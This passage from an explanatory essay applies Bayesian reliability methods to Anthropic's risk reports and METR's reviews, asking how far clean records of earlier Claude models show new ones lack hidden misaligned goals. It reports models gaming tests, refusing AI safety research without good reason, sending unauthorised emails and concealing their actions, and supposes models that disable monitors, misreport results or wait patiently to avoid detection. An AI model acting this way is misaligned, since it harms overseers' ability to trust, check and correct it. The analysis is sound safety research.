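| 0.5 | 8 | 1/10, or 10% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1/12, or 8.3% | 24% |
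| 1 | 12 | 1/14, or 7.1% | 21% |

Different groups can have different weights. The earlier example split the record into five text-only models, four with supervised tools and three unsupervised models. If each model in these groups has a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 1 respectively, the record is worth 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 clean releases, and the next unsupervised model has a 1/8 chance of failing. The weights for a known trend also converted the record into an equivalent number of clean releases, but they were based on how risk changed rather than on how relevant each release is.

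According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the power prior is that a₀ is hard to choose. One option is to base it on how well the old and new data agree. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) concludes that old data fully compatible with the new should count in full. But two clean records always look compatible. If chat models had a 1% risk and agents a 10% risk, both groups would be clean 61% of the time, and anyone who set a₀ by comparing the two records would then pool them.

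Another option is to treat the weight a₀ as unknown and give it a prior. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally probable at first, observing the four clean agents raises the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.57. The forecast for the next agent is 9.9%, almost the same as with a fixed weight of 0.5. The data still provide little information about the weight, so it may be most honest to show the forecast for several values.

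Discounting older models isn't always the cautious choice, because it discounts their failures too. If two of the eight chat models had failed severely, the forecast probability that the next agent fails severely would be 21% with full pooling, 20% with the chat models at half weight and 17% if they were ignored. A developer that discounted its old models only when they had failed would be choosing the method to get a lower forecast.

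### The worst prior an assessor would accept

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) criticises hierarchical models that engineers have proposed for safety-critical systems, including nuclear ones. An assessor has to specify a prior for every possible relationship between the systems' reliabilities, which few people can do realistically. It is also hard to show that the old and new systems are similar enough, especially if they depend on software.

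They use conservative Bayesian inference instead, which finds the worst prior consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can defend. This method produced the worst cases in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and Salako and Muhammad's pessimistic forecasts.

Counting only the four agents raises the limit on the next release's risk from 1.3% to 1.9% for the earlier assessor who was 90% sure that p is at most 1%, and from 3.2% to 6.9% for the one who was only 50% sure. With this method, the assessor doesn't need a complete prior but still has to decide which releases are relevant.

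Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim. The assessor who is 90% sure must place the remaining 10% of probability somewhere above p = 1%. For a forecast about the thirteenth release alone, the most pessimistic place is p = 8.9%. For the claim that the next twelve releases will all be clean, it is p = 6.8%, which gives the claim a probability of 86%. For a claim that p is below some target, it is just above the target. An assessor therefore can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

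Being cautious about the prior can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands required. Salako and Muhammad consider software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then suppose that the assessor specifies only the probabilities that prior gives to three ranges of p: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher. The worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many. As the assessor specifies the prior in more detail, the required number approaches 4,602.

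A single failure can make a rough outline of the prior useless. Suppose that one of the twelve releases had failed severely, and the assessor had still committed only to being 90% sure that p is at most 1%. The worst prior puts that 90% at exactly p = 0 and the remaining 10% just below p = 1. The failure rules out p = 0, which leaves only the value just below 1, so the thirteenth release could be almost certain to fail severely. The assessor can avoid this by also committing to a belief that p is not extremely small. If 80 of the 90 percentage points must lie between 0.1% and 1%, the thirteenth release's probability of severe failure is at most about 14%.

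Even a record with no failures may not reduce an assessor's doubt if the assessor commits to too little beforehand. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the doubt fell from 5% to 2.1% only because the assessor also committed to being 90% sure that at least 99% of products were free of faults. Without that commitment, the doubt stays at 5% however many fault-free products there are, because the worst prior puts the assessor's confidence and doubt on opposite sides of the 90% mark, but so close to it that both predict the record equally well.

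### Replacing a system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues apply the method to the common argument that a new system should be at least as reliable as the one it replaces. A nuclear plant might make this argument when it replaces a protection system with a newer design. Regulators accept similar reasoning. In the United States, some medical devices can get simplified approval if they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before.

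Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p_old, the new system's failure probability is at most

c × p_old + (1 − c) × 1

In the worst case, the new system is exactly as good as the old one if the assessor is right, and it is certain to fail if the assessor is wrong.

Tests of the new system can quickly improve on this. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's failure probability could be as high as 11%. After only ten demands without failure, this upper limit falls to 0.5%, because a system that fails every time could not have passed. Further testing brings the limit close to 0.1% but never below it, since the assessor's beliefs are consistent with both systems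 failing once in 1,000 demands. To go lower, the assessor needs some confidence that the old system was much better than that, or even free of faults.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In the toy case, where p is 0.01 or 0.2 with equal probability, suppose a new kind of model has the same risk as the old kind if the old risk was 0.01, but half the risk if it was 0.2.

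| Possible values of p | Forecast before any release | Forecast after twelve clean releases |
|---|---|---|
| Old kind: 0.01 or 0.2 | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| New kind: 0.01 or 0.1 | 5.5% | 3.2% |

After the same record of twelve releases without a failure, the forecast risk is higher for the new kind of model than for the old, even though the new kind is never riskier. A model type with a 20% risk would probably have failed within twelve releases, so the clean record nearly rules it out. A type with a 10% risk is more likely to survive that long, so the record is weaker evidence against it. Someone who used the old prior for the new models would estimate their risk at 2.4% and think this was cautious, when it is actually too low.

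### Doubt about the class

The formula for a replaced system also applies when an assessor doubts whether the thirteenth release belongs with the first twelve. Suppose that full pooling is right for models of the same class, so a thirteenth release in that class has a 1/14 chance of failing. Suppose also that the assessor is 90% sure the release belongs to the class and, to be cautious, assumes that it will fail if it is outside the class.

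1. The model belongs to the class and fails with probability 0.9 × 1/14, or 6.4%.
2. It doesn't belong, and so fails, with probability 0.1 × 1, or 10%.
3. The total is 16.4%.

About 61% of this risk comes from doubt about the class. The table shows how the forecast depends on that doubt and how little a much longer record would help.

| Doubt that the next model belongs to the class | Forecast after 12 clean releases | Forecast after 100 clean releases |
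|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 12% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25% | 30% | 26% |

No number of clean releases can bring the forecast below the probability that the next model falls outside the class, because those releases are evidence only about the class. With twelve clean releases, that probability adds more to the forecast than the class's own risk does once the probability exceeds 1/15, or 6.7%.

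Certain failure is an extreme assumption. If a model outside the class had a 50% risk, a 10% doubt would give a forecast of 11%. If it had the 1/6 risk that Laplace's rule gives for agents alone, the forecast would be 8.1%. Anyone using these lower figures needs evidence about models outside the class, which the record doesn't contain.

Confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which practitioners had put a number on that confidence. They give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. People wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the unit. Similarly, an AI model could be safe as a chatbot but no longer belong to its original class once a developer connects it to a company's email and payment systems, even if its weights stay the same.

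More direct evidence about the new model can reduce the doubt about whether it belongs to the class. If a model in the class always passes a certain pre-release test and a model outside it fails 80% of the time, passing reduces the doubt from 10% to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%, and the forecast from 16% to 9.2%. A longer record alone could not lower the forecast to 9.2%, because the original 10% doubt would keep it at 10% or higher.

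## How developers argue from their earlier models

Each time Anthropic assesses a new Claude model, it has to judge how much it can infer from the good behaviour of earlier models. Its risk reports from October 2025 to August 2026 contain successive versions of one argument about this, and METR has reviewed several of them.

Anthropic's argument concerns a hidden property of a model, whether it has dangerous coherent misaligned goals, rather than an incident. These are goals that the model pursues across a wide range of ordinary interactions and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. Such a model might routinely check for chances to disable the systems that monitor it. It might also slightly misreport research results until researchers trusted a safeguard that it could later exploit. A model could have such goals throughout its service life and never cause a severe failure, so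 anyone who counts an earlier model as free of them needs a reason to think that such goals would have become apparent.

### Deciding in advance which models are similar

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models Anthropic had in public use in summer 2025. They found a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by those models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They had studied Claude Opus 4 most closely. They wanted their analysis to apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks, so they left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, because a new model would have no such evidence.

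The report also set conditions that a later model would have to meet. Anthropic (2025) found that Opus 4.1 met them but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this as a claim about future models within a specified scope. In effect, Anthropic defined a reference class before it knew which future models would fit, which makes it harder to widen the class later to include a new model. The class was also narrow, since two recent models were already outside it when the report appeared.

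### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on experience with prior models, which starts from the lack of warning signs in them. Anthropic took this as evidence about its training only for models broadly similar to those earlier ones, so it also had to argue that Opus 4.6 was similar enough. It argued that Opus 4.6 was so close to Opus 4.5 in training and capability that the new model was very unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals. Anthropic thought a dramatic change in alignment was unlikely and that it would probably have caught a smaller one.

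Anthropic said that this was not a general argument for the safety of future models. It said the argument relied on an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and had shown no significant warning signs even though many people were looking for them. Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were doing work at least roughly aimed at finding serious misalignment in its released models.

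Anthropic also described two ways the argument could fail. Someone could tamper with the training data and change a model's alignment, even if its capabilities and the training method stayed the same. Or a model might do nothing noticeable for many months after release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thought the second very unlikely for models at or below the frontier at the time, because it expected intermediate failures to appear first. Barak's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares relies on the same expectation.

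An appendix adds that Anthropic had seen no major safety-relevant change in its past models' behavior between internal testing, wide internal use, ordinary public use and high-stakes public use. Problems that appeared after release had generally appeared in testing too. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the underlying problem, and testers had already seen it do so. The nearest thing to a counterexample was Opus 4.5, which sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic didn't find this in its own tests, but the UK AI Security Institute found it before the public release.

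If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only under test, at least some of its earlier models should have behaved differently after release. Their consistent behavior is evidence against such a tendency, though Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle evade detection both in testing and after release.

The assessment of Opus 4.6 relied on evidence about Opus 4.5 in a second way, because Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run or score parts of the alignment audit. Anthropic trusted these evaluators mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. If Opus 4.5 had hidden goals, the argument from similarity would fail and the audit would be less reliable, so the two are not fully independent reasons for confidence in Opus 4.6.

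### METR's doubts about similarity

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a separate report on Opus 4.6, which makes the same claim about that model's similarity to Opus 4.5. METR had private information from Anthropic about the changes in scale and training, and results from its own capability tests. METR concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

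METR nevertheless classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. It also agreed with the broader claim that near-future models from Anthropic's current training were relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals. The argument from Opus 4.5 was only one support for that claim, and METR could also consider the weeks Opus 4.6 itself had spent in public use without a major incident.

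METR and Anthropic also interpreted the models' known misbehaviour differently. For example, Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to an excessive drive to finish the work, and so did not treat it as a sign of hidden goals. METR agreed that the misaligned actions seen in testing were not strong evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but considered them weak evidence of some misaligned goals. Bayes' theorem can account for weak evidence that a yes-or-no record leaves out. If a model with dangerous goals is twice as likely to misbehave in this way as a model without them, seeing the misbehaviour doubles the odds that the model has such goals.

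METR noted some low-severity misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and inferred that other such behaviour might remain undetected. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

Anthropic listed conditions under which its conclusion would extend to other near-future models. METR mostly agreed with the extension but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that might give the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic.

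Outsiders have difficulty checking the claim of similarity because Anthropic removed some details from its public reports to protect intellectual property. METR saw the full text of the report it reviewed and thought that publishing the missing passages would not have improved the public's understanding much. But METR doubted the similarity partly because of private information, so readers of the public version would have had less reason to doubt it.

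### A larger jump in April

Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview. The increase in capability from Opus 4.6 to the new model was larger than the increases between earlier releases, and Anthropic said it therefore gave the argument from continuity less weight. It still thought the argument provided some evidence, because the aspects of development that matter most for alignment had changed less than the capabilities had.

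The update gave a clearer reason for trusting the record of the earlier models. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across a very large number of uses. If so, the absence of warning signs was good evidence that those models had no such goals. This reasoning was harder to apply to Mythos Preview, which was much better at software engineering and at getting around restrictions.

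Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to ordinary training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. In February, Anthropic counted this as some evidence about Opus 4.6, although the experiments mostly used older and weaker models. In April, it wrote that the difference in capability between those models and Mythos Preview significantly limited its confidence that the findings would carry over.

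Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively concealed what they were doing. In February, Anthropic had said that none of the exceptions it knew of in Opus 4.6 involved apparent attempts to hide what was happening from a monitor with access to the model's reasoning.

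Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that some of its statements about future models covered risks from alignment failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. An argument from experience is stronger for failures of a known kind, because a developer can measure whether a known problem is getting better.

### The August version

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) restates the argument as Claim 3.1, that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" in the models the report covers. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across many kinds of situation, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some. The report mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

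Of the three further claims, those based on attempts to train misaligned models and on the details of the training process support only "somewhat unlikely", and the one based on the alignment assessment supports "unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four claims together that such misalignment is "very unlikely". In February, the section on prior models had called dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6 "very unlikely". The definitions had changed by August, so the two verdicts are not exactly comparable, but the later report relies less on experience with prior models.

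Two of the limitations Anthropic listed bear directly on Claim 3.1. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, which would make a lack of warning signs weaker evidence. Capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, so even a well-understood predecessor could be a poor guide.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. The overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings still rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when explaining the change. The rating covers known and context-dependent misbehaviour as well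 as hidden pervasive goals, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was less confident in Claim 3.1.

The incidents still matter to that claim because they are evidence about how quickly people notice failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, that Anthropic had not noticed when it published its February report.

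METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. For the March review, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions, and METR had drawn on its own tests. The October review therefore checks Anthropic's reasoning more than the facts behind it, including how similar the new models were to the old.

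### The argument with one predecessor

Anthropic's February report lists 17 models released before Opus 4.6. If all 17 counted as exchangeable trials without dangerous goals, Laplace's rule would give Opus 4.6 a 1/19 chance of having them, or 5.3%, and the exact 95% upper bound would be 16%. Anthropic instead relied on a predecessor that was trained similarly and was not much less capable. If only Opus 4.5 qualifies, n is 1, so Laplace's forecast rises to 1/3 and the exact upper bound to 95%.

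Neither figure is close to "very unlikely", so the argument's strength must come from something other than the count. A simple model has three inputs.

- m is the probability that a model has dangerous goals, before anyone takes the predecessor's behaviour into account.
- d is the probability that people would have seen warning signs if the predecessor had such goals. For simplicity, a model without them never produces these signs.
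- r is the probability that the new model inherits its predecessor's alignment, whether good or bad. Otherwise the new model is a fresh draw, with probability m of having dangerous goals.

If nobody has seen warning signs, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the predecessor has dangerous goals:

m × (1 − d) / (1 − m × d)

The probability for the new model is r times this figure, plus (1 − r) × m. Suppose m is 20% and d and r are both 90%. The predecessor's probability then falls from 20% to 2.4%, and the new model's is 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 4.2%. The table varies d and r while keeping m at 20%.

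| Chance that warning signs would have appeared, d | New model's risk if r = 50% | If r = 90% | If r = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 12% | 11% |
| 90% | 11% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Improving only d or only r soon stops helping. To bring the risk from 20% down to 1%, r must be at least 95% even if people are certain to notice dangerous goals, and d must be about 96% even if the new model is certain to inherit its predecessor's alignment. The risk also depends on the starting value, m. With d and r both at 90%, the new model's risk is 13% if m is 50% and 1% if m is 5%. In this calculation, Anthropic's claims about its training incentives are reasons to set m low.

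The formula may even understate the risk from a new kind of model, because it gives a fresh draw the same 20% risk as before. A cautious assessor could treat doubt about the class as the replaced-system formula does and assume that a fresh draw certainly has dangerous goals, which would raise the 4.2% to 12%.

One closely watched predecessor can be stronger evidence than many releases. When d is 90%, seeing no warning signs reduces the odds that the predecessor has dangerous goals by a factor of ten. In the toy case where p was 0.01 or 0.2, shifting the odds between the two values by that much would take eleven clean releases.

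Adding more predecessors helps less than making the steps between models smaller. Suppose each generation inherits the alignment of the one before it with probability r, and people have a separate 90% chance of noticing dangerous goals in each earlier generation that has them. If m is 20%, the new model's risk is as follows:

| Similarity between neighbouring generations, r | One predecessor without warning signs | Two | Twelve |
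|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

At r = 90%, increasing the number of predecessors from two to twelve reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from the latest step, which developers can't test using records of earlier models. Small changes also accumulate, so if neighbouring generations have a correlation of 95%, the correlation between a model and the one twelve generations earlier is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

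Heavy use of a predecessor can raise d, even though a billion uses still count as one trial. Suppose a model with dangerous goals revealed them once in a million conversations, and people noticed one in a hundred of these cases. In a billion conversations they would notice about ten, and the chance of missing them all would be about 0.005%. The year of safe use in Lee and colleagues' safety-case example is evidence of this kind. It may make d high for the earlier versions, but it doesn't determine r, because it doesn't show how much the update changed.

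The patient model that Anthropic described never does anything noticeable, so no amount of use would expose it. Suppose that one in ten models with dangerous goals is like this, that people always notice the others, and that every generation inherits its predecessor's alignment exactly. The risk then falls from 20% to 2.4% after the first predecessor without warning signs, and more such predecessors don't lower it further. The second table is therefore too optimistic if the same kind of hidden goal would escape notice in every generation.

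Other lines of evidence may share this weakness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four arguments behind Anthropic's August conclusion divides the odds of dangerous goals by three. If the arguments are independent, together they reduce a 20% risk to 0.3%. But if there is a 5% chance that a model with dangerous goals could hide them well enough to make all four worthless, the risk is 1.5%. The argument from earlier models therefore depends heavily on Claim 1 of the August report, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

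A weaker predecessor is less able to hide its goals, so its clean record is more trustworthy, but it also differs more from the new model. A weaker predecessor with d = 99% and r = 60% would reduce the new model's risk from 20% to 8.1%, while a more capable one with d = 60% and r = 95% would reduce it to 9.6%. A developer is in the best position when the new model is a small step from one that people have good reason to think could not have deceived them. Opus 4.5 may have come close to this for Opus 4.6, although METR doubted that the step was small.

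Anthropic's April decision to give continuity less weight amounts to lowering r. If r fell from 90% to 70% while m and d stayed at 20% and 90%, the risk for the new model would rise from 4.2% to 7.7%. If greater capability also raised the risk of a fresh draw to 40%, the new model's risk would be 14%. Anthropic published no such numbers, so readers can't tell from its reports how much less weight it gave continuity.

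Evidence from the new model itself does not depend on r. Suppose its first weeks of public use have a 50% chance of revealing dangerous goals if it has them, and they reveal none. A risk of 4.2% then falls to 2.1%, and a risk of 11.2% falls to 5.9%. METR could therefore doubt the comparison with Opus 4.5 and still find the first weeks of Opus 4.6 reassuring.
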